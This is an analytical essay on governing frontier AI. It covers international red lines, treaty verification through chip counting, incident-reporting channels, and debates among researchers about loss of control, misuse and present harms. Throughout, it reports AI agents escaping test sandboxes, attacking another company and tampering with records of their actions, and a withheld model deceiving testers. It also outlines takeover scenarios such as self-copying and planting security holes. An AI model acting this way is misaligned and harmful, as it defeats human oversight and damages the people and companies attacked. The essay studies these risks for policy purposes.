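In September 2024, Western and Chinese scientists, including Bengio, Russell, Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of the Chinese search company Baidu, met in Venice and agreed on a plan. Gardels, in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, reproduces its recommendations in full. (He co-founded the institute that hosted the meeting.)

Fortune (2024) reports that, under the plan, each country would have an authority to respond to AI incidents and risks within its borders. States would agree on a minimum set of measures: model registration, disclosure by developers, and tripwires, which are capability levels that trigger an agreed response. An international body would bring the national authorities together and ensure that every state adopted these measures. It could later set standards for verifying that each state is keeping its promises, and states could close their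 markets to developers that failed to comply.

The scientists wanted developers to show their national authority that a system would not cross red lines drawn at an earlier meeting in Beijing. These forbid AI that can copy or improve itself without human help, seek power, or deceive its creators, as well as AI that enables people to build weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks. A model well short of a red line would need only limited testing. For a more capable model, the developer would have to submit a safety case, which states could require independent experts to approve before training continued.

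AI systems have already crossed some of those lines. OpenAI's agents have carried out a cyberattack, and the model OpenAI withheld in September deceived people. A government that adopted the Beijing list today might have to order models off the market or redefine the lines in terms of what a system does and how well its developer contains it.

Verification was the most original part of the plan. The scientists asked governments, companies and philanthropists to pay for independent research into ways for one state to check another's claims without seeing its secrets. They suggested outside audits, software that records what a developer has done, and mechanisms built into chips. They wanted funding for this and other safety research to grow eventually to a third of spending on AI research and development. At a follow-up meeting in Shanghai in July 2025, the group called for red lines that outsiders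 could verify and an international body to coordinate standards, according to *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world*.

### Red lines by the end of 2026

Two months after Shanghai, more than 200 public figures called for international red lines on AI by the end of 2026. According to Datamation's *Over 200 Leaders Urge Immediate Global AI Rules to Prevent Crisis*, they wanted to ban some uses of AI, such as controlling lethal weapons or impersonating people, and some behaviours of AI systems, such as replicating without human oversight. The distinction matters because a government can punish a person for a banned use, but only the developer can prevent most of the banned behaviours.

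eWeek's *200 Experts Demand Global AI Red Lines by 2026* describes the suggested route. Governments would draft the lines, scientists would publish standards for checking them, and global forums would endorse them in 2026. A binding treaty would follow.

As of early December 2026, governments have not agreed on such a list. Since February 2025, the EU has banned a few uses of AI, such as social scoring, but only within its territory. Two developments this autumn come closer to what the signatories wanted.

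On 21 September, 22 political leaders endorsed "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models", which Finland's president and Norway's prime minister had launched. The signatories want developers to test models before deployment and give independent evaluators access. They also want UN members to explore a new institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI reaches certain capabilities. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the call is not binding and does not specify those capabilities. The United States and China, the two countries whose consent matters most, did not sign, and neither did Britain or France.

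In November, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to Bessent. This is a kind of red line, and it is broader than the 2024 agreement between President Biden and Xi that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. But Bessent spoke of "major" military actions, so the two countries could disagree about which actions it covers, and neither can easily see whether an officer on the other side considered a computer's recommendation or simply approved it.

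### The letter of 13 October

The scientists who wrote in October, about 400 people from 34 countries, asked for something narrower, an international body to set containment standards for AI models with advanced hacking skills and keep a registry of serious incidents. They want frontier models to be air-gapped at first (run on computers with no connection to outside networks) and watched by independent overseers, reports CNA, a Singaporean broadcaster. They also want developers to adopt strict containment immediately, before governments create the body.

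According to BetaKit, the signatories want developers to report every security incident involving a containment failure, and want the reports eventually made public so others can learn from them. David Lie, a University of Toronto professor who signed the letter, told BetaKit that the group had talked to people in both AI and computer security before drafting it.

Requiring containment is a more modest request than a ban or a licence to train, and rivals should find it easier to accept. A developer gains nothing when its model escapes, so a country that requires containment benefits even if its rival doesn't require it. The requirement is also consistent with LeCun's view that the recent incidents were mainly engineering failures, though he didn't sign.

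However, an air gap cannot be permanent, because most customers need a model connected to other systems. It would offer protection during testing and early internal use, when this year's best-known escapes happened, but it would not protect the public after release. For the registry to work, every country would also have to count the same kinds of events. Bengio asked the UN Security Council on 23 September for a common definition of AI incidents and a shared way to report them, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026).

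### Is AI like nuclear weapons?

Bengio told the news agency AFP in September that AI is "an international challenge, a bit like nuclear weapons", The Straits Times reported. The words "a bit" are important because they make the comparison only a partial one.

The comparison works best as evidence that enemies can make deals. The United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war over Cuba in October 1962. By the following August they had set up a hotline and signed a treaty against nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water. They did not trust each other, but each could detect most such tests from a distance. They left out underground tests, which can be hard to tell from earthquakes, because they could not agree on inspections.

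Scientists helped bring this about. Gardels compares the Venice meeting with the Pugwash conferences, which brought Soviet and Western scientists together from 1957 and later shared the Nobel Peace Prize.

Nuclear bombs are easier to track than AI models because they need plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which nobody can copy. International inspectors assume that a country needs about 8 kilograms of plutonium for its first bomb, so they can look for missing kilograms. A finished AI model is a file that can be copied, and it has thousands of peaceful uses. Unlike nuclear bombs, most of the important models belong to private companies rather than governments.

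Biological weapons may be a closer comparison to AI. A laboratory that makes vaccines can look much like one that makes weapons, and inspectors cannot measure knowledge. More than 100 countries joined the 1972 treaty that bans biological weapons, but the treaty has no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly ran a weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people.

Another weakness of the nuclear model is that agreements took years to reach. The test ban came 18 years after the first bomb, and the main treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons came five years after that. Agreements can also lapse, as the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons did in February 2026. When Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin met in November, they agreed only to keep discussing how to reduce nuclear risks, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and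 Putin but offers few results* (2026).

### What can inspectors count?

Advanced chips are the closest thing in AI to plutonium. Inspectors could count the chips but would find it much harder to learn what they had been used for.

| What a treaty might limit | Can outsiders see it? | How a country could cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Mostly, through factory and sales records | Smuggle them or make them secretly |
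| Data centres | Large ones, by satellite | Use many small sites |
| Electricity | Yes, through meters and power lines | Share a site with ordinary computing |
| The work the chips do | Only with access to the site or special devices | Describe training as customer service |
| Training methods | No | Keep them in private files and people's heads |
| Copied weights | No | Carry them out on a portable drive |

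Training a large model takes so much computation that cheating in secret would be slow. Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, can perform about 10¹⁵ calculations a second, and a training run typically uses around 40 per cent of that capacity. At that rate, 100,000 of them would need about a month to reach 10²⁶ calculations, the threshold in California's law. With cooling, they would draw roughly 140 megawatts, enough for more than 100,000 American homes. A country could hide 10,000 chips far more easily, but the same run would take almost ten months.

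This advantage shrinks as training becomes more efficient. At the pace reported in *Science*, training the same model would take a sixteenth as many chips after three years. China's efforts to replace American chips also reduce what Washington can learn from sales records. Bessent told CNBC that Chinese companies had ordered few of the Nvidia chips they were allowed to buy while they tried to build their own supply, though he thinks they are probably many years behind.

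A model's weights are almost impossible to control once they leak. A trillion weights, at two bytes each, fit on a pocket-sized two-terabyte drive. Anyone with the file can run the model on far fewer chips than its developer needed to train it.

In 2023, Yonadav Shavit of Harvard proposed a way to check what chips are used for. Chips would occasionally save a fingerprint of the model they were training. The developer would later hand over a record of how the model was trained, and inspectors would repeat small parts of the training to see whether the fingerprint matched. They could examine a random sample of chips. If a country had used 1 per cent of its declared chips for a forbidden run, a sample of 300 would have about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of those chips. The method fails if the country never declared the chips it used, so inspectors would need a reliable count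 first.

In 2025, Mauricio Baker and colleagues described six largely independent ways to check compliance with a treaty, so that a cheat who got past one might still be caught by another. One uses security features inside the chip, two use monitoring devices attached to it, and three depend on people, for example by protecting whistleblowers. They warned that much of the technology did not yet exist or had not faced serious attempts to break it. A government that signed a treaty now would have to rely mainly on counting hardware, inspecting sites and talking to employees.

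Even good monitoring of chips would do little to enforce the containment standards that the October signatories want, because a dangerous test can use too little computing power to stand out. Inspectors would have to examine the test's connections to other networks and read its logs, and no state has yet agreed to let a rival's inspectors do that.

### The bodies and talks that exist

The United Nations created a scientific panel on AI in 2025, along with an annual dialogue among governments. It scheduled the first dialogue for Geneva in July 2026 and the second for New York in 2027. The panel's 40 members serve as individuals and assess evidence on non-military AI only. Neither the panel nor the dialogue can inspect developers or issue binding orders.

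The panel can work quickly. It reported on the Hugging Face breach on 21 September, two months after OpenAI admitted responsibility. Its scientists found that basic cybersecurity had been neglected and that safeguards were not keeping up with AI's abilities. They did not predict a severe loss of control. According to Lianhe Zaobao's *20多国发联合声明 吁对前沿AI设具约束力安全措施*, they recommended several layers of protection, as in aviation and nuclear power. These would limit the tools agents can use, record and monitor what agents do, and make it possible to cut them off.

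Governments also have a network of AI institutes, which the United States, Britain, the EU and seven other countries founded in November 2024. Its members compare testing methods and run joint tests. China is not a member. This autumn the United States blocked the sharing of models with Britain, which showed that membership doesn't guarantee access even between close allies.

Trump has been readier to deal with China than to accept a global body. *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (Karadeglija, 2026) reports that he told the UN General Assembly on 22 September that his country rejected any attempt to build a "globalist scheme" to control AI. Three days later the White House announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the texts the two governments published, which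 are nearly identical. The Americans wrote "super intelligence" where the Chinese wrote "AI", and promised the next exchange by November rather than in November.

Bessent said on 10 November that the dialogue should prevent misunderstandings and that he expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he saw the coming meeting in Shenzhen as a chance to advance the dialogue. Trump and Xi met there on 19 November. It is unclear whether the dialogue held a separate session.

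The Chinese state newspaper Global Times reported in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) that Xi called for better coordination against AI's safety risks and said that AI must always remain under human control. Trump announced the next day that the two countries would create "joint guardrails", but KJZZ notes that he gave no details of their content or timing. The presidents are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

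The incident channel could be valuable even if nothing else follows. If AI agents escaped from an American test and broke into a Chinese bank, Chinese officials might mistake this for an attack by the US government, and a prompt call could prevent retaliation. But US officials can pass on only what they know, and in July OpenAI needed a week to work out that its own agents were responsible. The channel will therefore work only as well as each country's own incident reporting.

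### Canada's technology stability board

Canada has a proposal that falls between a UN agency and a two-power deal. Its AI minister, Evan Solomon, and prime minister, Mark Carney, want a "technology stability board" modelled on the Financial Stability Board, which the G20 set up in 2009 after the financial crisis. In September, Solomon said the new board would evaluate AI models before release to make sure they did what they were supposed to, according to Narcity's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*. According to BetaKit, the board would also include a way to report incidents.

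The financial board has some features that would be useful in an international body for AI. It needed no treaty, which saved years, and both the United States and China belong to it. Central banks and finance ministries meet there, agree on standards and review one another's progress. But its decisions are not legally binding, and its members' national supervisors, not the board, inspect banks.

A board that tested AI models itself would thus do much more than the body it is modeled on, and would need its own experts and access to unreleased systems. A more realistic version would set common tests for national institutes to run and let each country accept the others' results, which is close to what the Venice scientists proposed. This would also spare developers from repeating the same test in every country.

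On 3 December Solomon said the need for a global safety board had become more urgent. A few days earlier, an apparently AI-aided attack on Canadian government systems had affected at least 4,600 people and organisations. Solomon did not say whether anyone had agreed to create the board, according to Global News' *AI minister says Canada urgently needs global safety board* (2026). He had discussed it with other G7 countries in September. If Canada starts with the G7, which does not include China, it will probably get a board sooner, but one that cannot directly influence Chinese developers.

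### Would the rules bind only the careful?

Sceptics object that careful countries would obey international rules while reckless ones only pretended to. The Soviet biological weapons programme shows that a major power can keep up this pretence for years. The objection is especially strong against a limit on AI training, because a country that secretly broke it could gain a lead, and inspectors cannot yet check most of what they would need to.

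The objection is weak for containment and incident reporting. Even if China ignored a containment standard, the United States would be better off without escaped agents in its own networks. Testing would be somewhat slower, but probably not by enough to decide the race. American developers are also hard to present as the careful side that needs protection from such rules, because so many of this year's known escapes were theirs.

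A treaty can also make obligations conditional. Either side could suspend its limits if the other refused an inspection, and the states that control the chip supply could cut off a country that cheated. Xinhua reports that Amodei wants to begin with agreements every country can support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, and with ways to verify compliance. This would let inspectors practise before any country's military position depended on them. But a ban on what governments already say they oppose may change little. Chip supply may also be a poor basis for cooperation, since China's foreign and commerce ministries have objected to the latest American chip controls.

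No treaty would bind a criminal gang that had downloaded an open model. Governments could only agree on rules that apply before a model's weights are released, such as requiring developers in both countries to submit their most capable models for testing. Chinese officials have their own reason to want this, because hackers can use a Chinese model against Chinese hospitals and banks. Trump has not said whether the joint guardrails will cover open models.

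## Which risks should governments put first?

Researchers who want governments to do more about AI disagree about where to start. Hinton, Bengio and Russell worry most about loss of control. Others would start with criminals who use AI, with discrimination and corporate power, or with making society more resilient. Yann LeCun sees no danger to human survival. Their proposals overlap more than their arguments do, so a government could adopt many of them without deciding who is right. But it has to choose when it allocates money and expert staff, and when it considers banning a technology.

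### Loss of control

The rewards developers use in training rarely capture everything they want, so an AI system may learn to earn those rewards in ways the developers didn't intend. Training also can't cover every situation. Russell adds in his 2019 book *Human Compatible* that almost any goal gives a machine a reason to keep itself running, because a robot that has to fetch coffee, for example, can't do it after someone switches it off.

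A system with a harmful goal and enough skill might then become hard to stop. Bengio and colleagues suggest that it could copy itself across servers as computer worms do, acquire money, win people's trust, and plant security holes in software it helps write. They also describe how people could hand over control without any AI plotting to take it. If AI makes decisions faster and more cheaply than people, companies and armies that insist on human checks may lose to rivals that drop them, leaving AI systems to run important parts of society.

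These researchers put loss of control first mainly because it may be permanent. A country can rebuild a hacked hospital network, but it might be unable to regain control of advanced AI once it has lost it. They therefore want governments to be able to license or halt AI development before harm occurs.

This year's events made Bengio more worried. In January, Fortune (2026) reported that he had become more optimistic about a technical solution, though he still wanted safeguards to keep it from becoming "a tool of domination". In July he called the Hugging Face breach a "wake-up call" and said controlled tests had shown agents cheating and deceiving for months (The Indian Express, *Godfather of AI calls OpenAI-linked AI agent data breach ‘deeply concerning’*). By November he expected trouble sooner than before. Hinton thinks Congress has "maybe a year" to act (Common Dreams, *Urgent Calls to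 Halt AI Race Grow*), but he also told the Guardian that his gut feeling is that people are still in control (Tom's Guide).

The breach supports the early steps of the argument, because agents broke out of their test and attacked another company without anyone telling them to. It doesn't support the last steps, because people could still stop the agents after finding out whose they were.

### Misuse

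Hinton himself has ranked misuse first in the short term. On the podcast The Diary of a CEO in 2025, he said it accounts for "most of the risks and all of the short-term risks". This is consistent with his fear of extinction, because he thinks misuse is likelier and will come sooner, but loss of control would be worse. Since the July breach, his claim about "all" short-term risks is too strong.

Hacking is the most urgent risk. In August 2026, OpenAI warned in an open letter, *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, that AI-enabled attacks would become far more widespread within months and that defenders had limited time to fix old weaknesses. OpenAI wants governments to pay for the defence of services that cannot afford it, such as hospitals and water utilities, and to give those services AI tools and hands-on help. It also wants governments to share intelligence and coordinate recovery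 across borders. The attacks on British and Canadian government systems in November suggest that the timing it predicted was about right. However, OpenAI sells the kind of tools it wants defenders to have, and it proposed no binding rule for developers.

An attack with an engineered pathogen is much less likely than a hack but could kill far more people. Governments can act outside the AI industry to prevent one, because somebody who wants to build a virus usually has to order DNA from a company. In October 2025, Microsoft scientists reported in *Science* that AI tools could redesign toxic proteins so that some of the software used to screen DNA orders missed them. After suppliers updated the software, it caught about 97 per cent of the versions most likely to work. Screening has been largely voluntary, so making it compulsory would be a cheap first step.

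People can put misuse first without a theory of AI systems' goals. In Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, two long-standing critics of environmental alarmism write that software can do terrible damage without being autonomous or self-aware. They want governments to examine the actual paths to a disaster, which they expect to look much like older risks.

Some of the remedies also work against loss of control. A well-secured server keeps out both a criminal's agent and a developer's escaped agent. Prosecution does not work against loss of control, because the threat of prison deters a hacker but not an agent.

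### Present harms

Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and Margaret Mitchell would start with the people AI is already hurting. Gebru and Mitchell led Google's AI ethics team until the company forced them out, and Bender is a linguist at the University of Washington. In a 2021 paper, they called language models "stochastic parrots", meaning programs that string together likely words without understanding them.

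The harms they point to are the best documented. In 2018 Gebru and Joy Buolamwini tested three companies' programs for guessing a person's sex from a photograph. The programs had error rates of up to 34.7 per cent for darker-skinned women and at most 0.8 per cent for lighter-skinned men. The Dutch tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of benefit fraud, with the help of a system that treated foreign nationality as a sign of risk. The Dutch government resigned over the scandal in 2021.

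The Nation's *The Real AI Threat Is Already Here* cites a more extreme example from war. The Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham reported that Israel's army used a system called Lavender to draw up lists of people to kill in Gaza. His sources said officers sometimes spent about 20 seconds on a name before approving it. The army denied using AI to identify terrorists. If the report is right, the system did what its users wanted, so research into keeping AI obedient would not have helped the victims. A rule requiring human involvement would also have done little if a 20-second review satisfied it.

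In March 2023, Gebru, Bender, Mitchell and a co-author responded to the letter that asked for a six-month pause by calling for laws that would make companies disclose what data they train on, label synthetic content, and answer for what their products produce. They also demanded that builders show their products are safe to use. Bengio and Hinton asked for something close to this a year later, but Gebru and her co-authors wanted it for ordinary products as well as extreme ones.

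The events of 2026 have not changed Gebru's mind. She told CNN, according to Fakti.bg's *AI Should Not Be Reduced to a National Security Issue*, that treating AI as a security matter removes decisions from public debate and hides both discrimination and the power of a few companies. She wants citizens to help decide what technology gets built and who is responsible for it.

She is less convincing about the technology itself. According to MDZ's *Por qué el discurso apocalíptico de la IA*, she thinks OpenAI uses advances in mathematics to impress ordinary people and spread a false story about superintelligence. But those advances also impressed the independent mathematicians who wrote to the Royal Society in September.

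The left is divided on the question. In *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, published in The Nation, Futrelle (2026) urged readers to be afraid and called for aggressive regulation. A month later, the magazine told its readers to look at Gaza instead of a future apocalypse.

Mitchell's criticism of Hinton is partly personal. In 2023 she called it a privilege that he could skip over discrimination and hate speech "to worry about something farther off", and complained that he had not spoken out while he had power at Google, TRT World reported. The complaint is fair, but he may still be right about the risk of losing control of AI. Hinton also expects AI to cause "massive unemployment and a huge rise in profits", which he blames on capitalism rather than the technology. Bengio had voiced concern about jobs, biased data and automated weapons for years before ChatGPT.

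### Resilience instead of restriction

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue that AI is a normal technology. They mean that it may change the world as much as electricity did, but gradually, because organisations need time to adapt. In Persuasion's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan calls mass unemployment and existential threats "valid things to worry about", though he expects AI's large effects to take decades.

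*AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, proposes resilience (society's ability to withstand and recover from harm) as the main answer to catastrophic risk. It also warns that drastic measures to contain a superintelligence could make matters worse.

*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published by AI as Normal Technology in May 2026, explains what is meant by drastic measures. Under its definition, an intervention is more extraordinary if it acts on a predicted harm instead of a demonstrated one, restricts people who are not responsible for the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking. It argues that the more of these features an intervention has, the stronger its justification should be.

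The Commerce Department's block on two Anthropic models in June had all three features. Officials feared that other people would misuse the models, restricted the company that built them, and used export controls to do it. An incident-reporting law passed by Congress has none of them. A ban on superintelligence would have the first even if Congress passed it in the ordinary way.

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that restrictions can work for long, because the core techniques of AI are widely known and rivals can match the best models within months. A government that kept trying to contain dangerous abilities would have to restrict open models, then online access to closed ones, and perhaps the movement of researchers. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather use the months before rivals catch up to strengthen defences. They still accept some modest restrictions, and think voluntary testing before release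 could give defenders useful time.

In a 2024 reply, Bengio and colleagues agreed that society needs tools to detect and defend against attacks, but they expected AI systems eventually to get round human-built defences. Stronger defences would then have to use AI, and people would first need to know how to make that AI trustworthy. Resilience also depends on steady public spending, which governments often neglect, as the staff cuts at CISA show. Narayanan and Kapoor admit the difficulty. They blame a rigid federal government, and say politicians find it easier to justify rules for AI companies than for society at large.

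The incidents did change their minds on some points. In September 2026, they wrote in AI as Normal Technology's *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents* that they had paid too little attention to dangers during development and testing, been too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and underestimated how fast AI could improve at hacking. Earlier, in *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides for the World Bank, Narayanan had written that "we're on track" in preparing for catastrophic risk.

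They now want the law to make developers clearly liable for what their agents do, and standards for how developers organise their safety work. This fits their own test, because the developer is responsible when an agent escapes, so a rule for developers no longer restricts a bystander.

They still believe that AI will develop continuously enough for society to learn from small failures. They point out that this summer's agents attracted wide attention while they were still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding what they had done. That is somewhat reassuring, but the developers were slow to notice what the agents were doing.

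### Was it just bad engineering?

LeCun told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that he has "zero concerns" about the incidents, which he called "totally preventable". He said the agents had done exactly what people asked of them. They were supposed to be in sandboxes, closed environments for testing software, but these were "leaky and horribly designed". He thinks many AI companies don't understand cybersecurity. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also holds OpenAI's managers responsible, and an OpenAI safety researcher has named poor security as one of the main reasons AI might do great harm.

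The evidence supports much of this. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that methods already available would have prevented the July breach, and the UN's scientific panel found that developers had neglected basic cybersecurity. But nobody asked the agents to attack another company or tamper with records of what they had done. A flawed sandbox explains how they got out, but not why they then behaved that way. It explains even less about the model that OpenAI held back in September, which had deceived people during tests.

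LeCun also doubts that today's systems could become a threat to humanity. At the VivaTech conference in Paris, he said that large language models, the type behind today's chatbots and agents, are "simply not a path to human-level intelligence", according to French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled*. He accepts that they are already superhuman at translation and some kinds of coding. He has a commercial reason to hold this view, because his company, AMI Labs, is developing a different approach, but he held it long before he founded the company. However, a system could break into a bank's computers without having human-level intelligence in every field.

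The dispute over the incidents is mostly factual and centres on whether containment can keep pace with more capable agents. LeCun thinks good engineering is enough. Narayanan and Kapoor are cautiously optimistic, but only if developers and governments invest much more in controlling agents, which they consider an unsolved problem. Bengio expects systems to become too capable for the defences to contain.

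Governments could gather evidence on whether agents escape only from careless developers by requiring incident reports to describe the safeguards that were in place. If escapes nearly stop once developers adopt good security, LeCun is probably right about this generation of systems. If they continue, Bengio's case for slowing down becomes much stronger. Enforceable security standards make sense in the meantime on either view.

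### How should a government weigh a small chance of a vast harm?

People who agree on the facts of the incidents can still disagree about the risk of extinction, because nobody knows how likely it is. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, puts the chance of extinction within the next decade above 10 per cent. Hinton called that estimate "not unreasonable" on the BBC's Newsnight, according to Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*.

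In a July 2024 essay listed in *At a glance*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that estimates of the probability of extinction from AI are too unreliable to inform policy. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car accident from millions of earlier accidents, and an astronomer can calculate an asteroid's path. Extinction from AI has no precedent and no agreed theory, so any estimate of its probability is a personal judgement expressed as a number. Big Technology's *It's Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation* similarly warns against mistaking researchers' confidence for knowledge.

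*Big bang, low bar*, an article from 2024, argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the lower its probability must be for people to safely ignore it. On this view, the editors of *Nature* made a mistake in 2023 when they asked people to stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday because AI poses risks today. Even if today's risks are more certain, the risk of a future doomsday may still be too large to ignore.

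A made-up example shows where the two sides disagree. Suppose an AI catastrophe would do $10 trillion of damage. A reporting rule that cost $1 billion and removed a tenth of the risk would be worth having if the chance of a catastrophe were above 0.1 per cent. A pause that cost $250 billion and removed half of the risk would be worth it only if the chance were above 5 per cent. Somebody who puts the chance at 1 per cent and somebody who puts it at 10 per cent would both support the reporting rule, but only the second would support the pause.

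Now suppose the catastrophe is extinction, and somebody considers it 100 times as bad. The pause becomes worthwhile at a chance of only 0.05 per cent. Critics distrust this arithmetic because the value placed on extinction decides the result, and almost any guess at the probability will justify the pause.

Narayanan and Kapoor are right that a government cannot base a budget on Hubinger's 10 per cent estimate. But the estimate's unreliability doesn't show that the risk is low, and treating the risk as zero is also a guess. Governments should begin with measures that are worth their cost across a wide range of estimates, and ask for better evidence before adopting the expensive ones.

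### Who gains from the warnings?

Some critics think the warnings serve AI companies. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, accuses Anthropic of using fear to get rules that would protect it from competitors. The Nation reports that Richard Seymour, a writer on the left, regards exaggerated threats from AI as corporate hype.

The claim that the warnings are advertising is weak. As Big Technology points out, the warnings encourage politicians to call for pauses just when OpenAI and Anthropic need to grow before selling shares to the public. LeCun, who has no wish to defend these companies, calls talk of extinction "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine".

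Sara Hooker, a former Google researcher who co-founded the company Adaption, has a better objection. She doesn't consider extinction a credible risk and worries more about misinformation and who gets access to AI. In NDTV's *Extinction Not A Credible Risk*, she asks who would decide which companies slow down. If a few large developers set the pace, they also decide when others may catch up. Her objection applies to a slowdown the companies arrange among themselves, but much less to rules a legislature makes for all of them.

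The way people describe an incident can also shift responsibility. Virginia Dignum, a professor of responsible AI in Sweden, replied to Bengio in July that calling an agent reckless takes attention away from the organisation that built it and failed to contain it. A government that sees the agent as the problem may turn to research on making agents behave, rather than to mandatory tests, incident reports and liability for the company. Dignum is right that a company shouldn't be able to present a poor test as something outside its control. But governments can fund the research and hold the company responsible, and Bengio's proposals include both.

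Almost everyone in this debate has something to gain. Bengio leads an institute that works on one of the remedies, LeCun is selling an alternative to language models, and Gebru is about to publish a book about the industry. These interests are a reason to check their claims, though we can't tell from them who is right.

### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

This is the most testable of the critics' claims. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested part of it in three online experiments with 10,800 people in total, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). Some participants saw five news headlines about existential threats from AI, others saw five about immediate harms or five about benefits, and a control group saw none. The researchers had used ChatGPT to rewrite real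 headlines in the style of the New York Times, so that tone would not affect the answers. Participants then rated what AI could do, how likely various outcomes were, and how much they would matter.

| Study | Date | Participants |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | February 2024 | 3,000 in the United States |
| 2 | May 2024 | 1,500 in the United States and 1,500 in Britain |
| 3 | June 2024 | 4,800 in the United States |

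The headlines about existential threats raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but did not consistently reduce their concern about immediate harms. Participants also thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

One exception was in the second study, where people who had read about existential threats rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This difference fell just short of the usual standard for statistical significance after a correction for the number of hypotheses tested. The third study was larger and found no such drop. The claim that existential warnings distract ordinary people from immediate harms therefore looks weak, at least in the minutes after they read a few headlines.

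The experiments cannot show how legislators behave. Participants rated each risk separately, so they could worry a lot about one without worrying less about the other. A committee, however, can hold only a limited number of hearings, and a bill on superintelligence can displace one on hiring software. The experiments also took place two years before this year's incidents, and five headlines are much less exposure than months of news. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, therefore treats the effect on funding, expertise and regulators' attention as an open question.

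Congress has so far put a present harm first. In May 2025 Trump signed the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. Congress has passed nothing comparable on loss of control, though that may change. In November Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic congresswoman, said the "top priority in Congress" must be to rein in frontier developers, pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. Gebru complains that politicians hastily write bills in response to companies' press releases, without consulting expert mathematicians, and that the laws are badly drafted as a result. The very broad definition of superintelligence in the summary of the Sanders and Casar bill suggests she has a point.

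Britain offers a clearer case of one risk displacing another. In February 2025 the government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and announced that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The institute had to narrow its work, and it dropped discrimination as part of that. But the government said the reason was national security and crime, which fits Gebru's complaint about the security agenda better than the complaint about extinction.

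Emily Bender objects that news coverage treats people inside the AI industry as the authorities and leaves critics in what Prospect calls the "sceptics box". Legislators could correct for this quite easily by inviting people who have studied wrongful arrests or welfare algorithms to the same hearings as the developers.

### Which measures help with several risks?

Bengio and colleagues wrote in *Science* that present and future dangers are "not a question of either/or", because they often have similar causes and solutions. The table compares that claim with the main proposals.

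| Measure | Loss of control | Misuse | Systemic harm | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | Yes | Yes | Very little |
| Incident reports | Yes | Yes | Only if the law counts harms such as discrimination | Little |
| Liability | Yes, for limited damage | Partly, since a criminal shares the blame | Yes, if victims can prove the harm | Court time |
| Outside audits | Yes | Yes | Only if auditors examine how customers use the system | Scarce experts |
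| Stronger cyber and health defences | Partly | Yes | Little | Public money |
| Rules against discrimination in hiring, lending and benefits | No | No | Yes | Inspectors |
| Licences to train | Yes | Partly | Little | Scarce experts and some delay |
| Ban on superintelligence | Yes, if states can enforce it | Little, because existing models remain | Some future harm, such as job losses | The benefits of the most advanced systems |

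The claim holds up well for the first four measures because they all address the problem of needing facts that somebody else holds. A rejected job applicant and a hacked company both have this problem, and a court order or an honest employee can reveal the facts in either case.

It holds only if legislators write the definitions broadly enough. The July text of the FRONTIER Act counts only deaths, serious injuries and property damage towards a catastrophic risk, so it would not cover a hiring system that unfairly rejected 100,000 women. The EU's AI Act shows that one reporting system can cover both kinds of harm, since its definition of a serious incident also includes breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights.

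Staff time is harder to divide between risks than money. Increasing CAISI's budget tenfold would cost the United States another $90 million a year, which is small by federal standards. But few experts can examine a frontier model, and those who understand pathogens cannot easily judge a system that screens job applicants. Governments can avoid some of the competition for these experts by leaving discrimination to the equality and labour agencies that already enforce the law, and giving those agencies the right to see employers' software and data. The frontier specialists could then work on containment and hacking, where there has already been harm and there is little time to prepare.

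A ban on superintelligence would sacrifice possible benefits to avoid a danger whose size nobody can measure, and it would not help people whom existing systems treat unfairly. Hooker similarly calls a slowdown largely cosmetic because capable models are already in people's hands. She is right about current models, but too dismissive if Bengio is right about the next generation.

The sharpest conflict could come from a political bargain over preemption, in which Congress overrides state laws such as Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination in return for new duties on frontier developers. This would reduce one risk by giving up protection against another. Addressing the first risk doesn't require that exchange, and legislators could refuse it by limiting preemption to state laws on frontier models.

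## Could a stronger state fail, or do harm itself?

Most of the measures that Hinton and Bengio support would give officials more power over a few companies, and officials can abuse that power or use it badly. In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw its two newest models without telling the public why. Critics also expect the largest developers to turn safety rules to their advantage, and some fear what a government that controlled frontier AI could do to its citizens. Even a well-meaning regulator may be too slow or too cautious.

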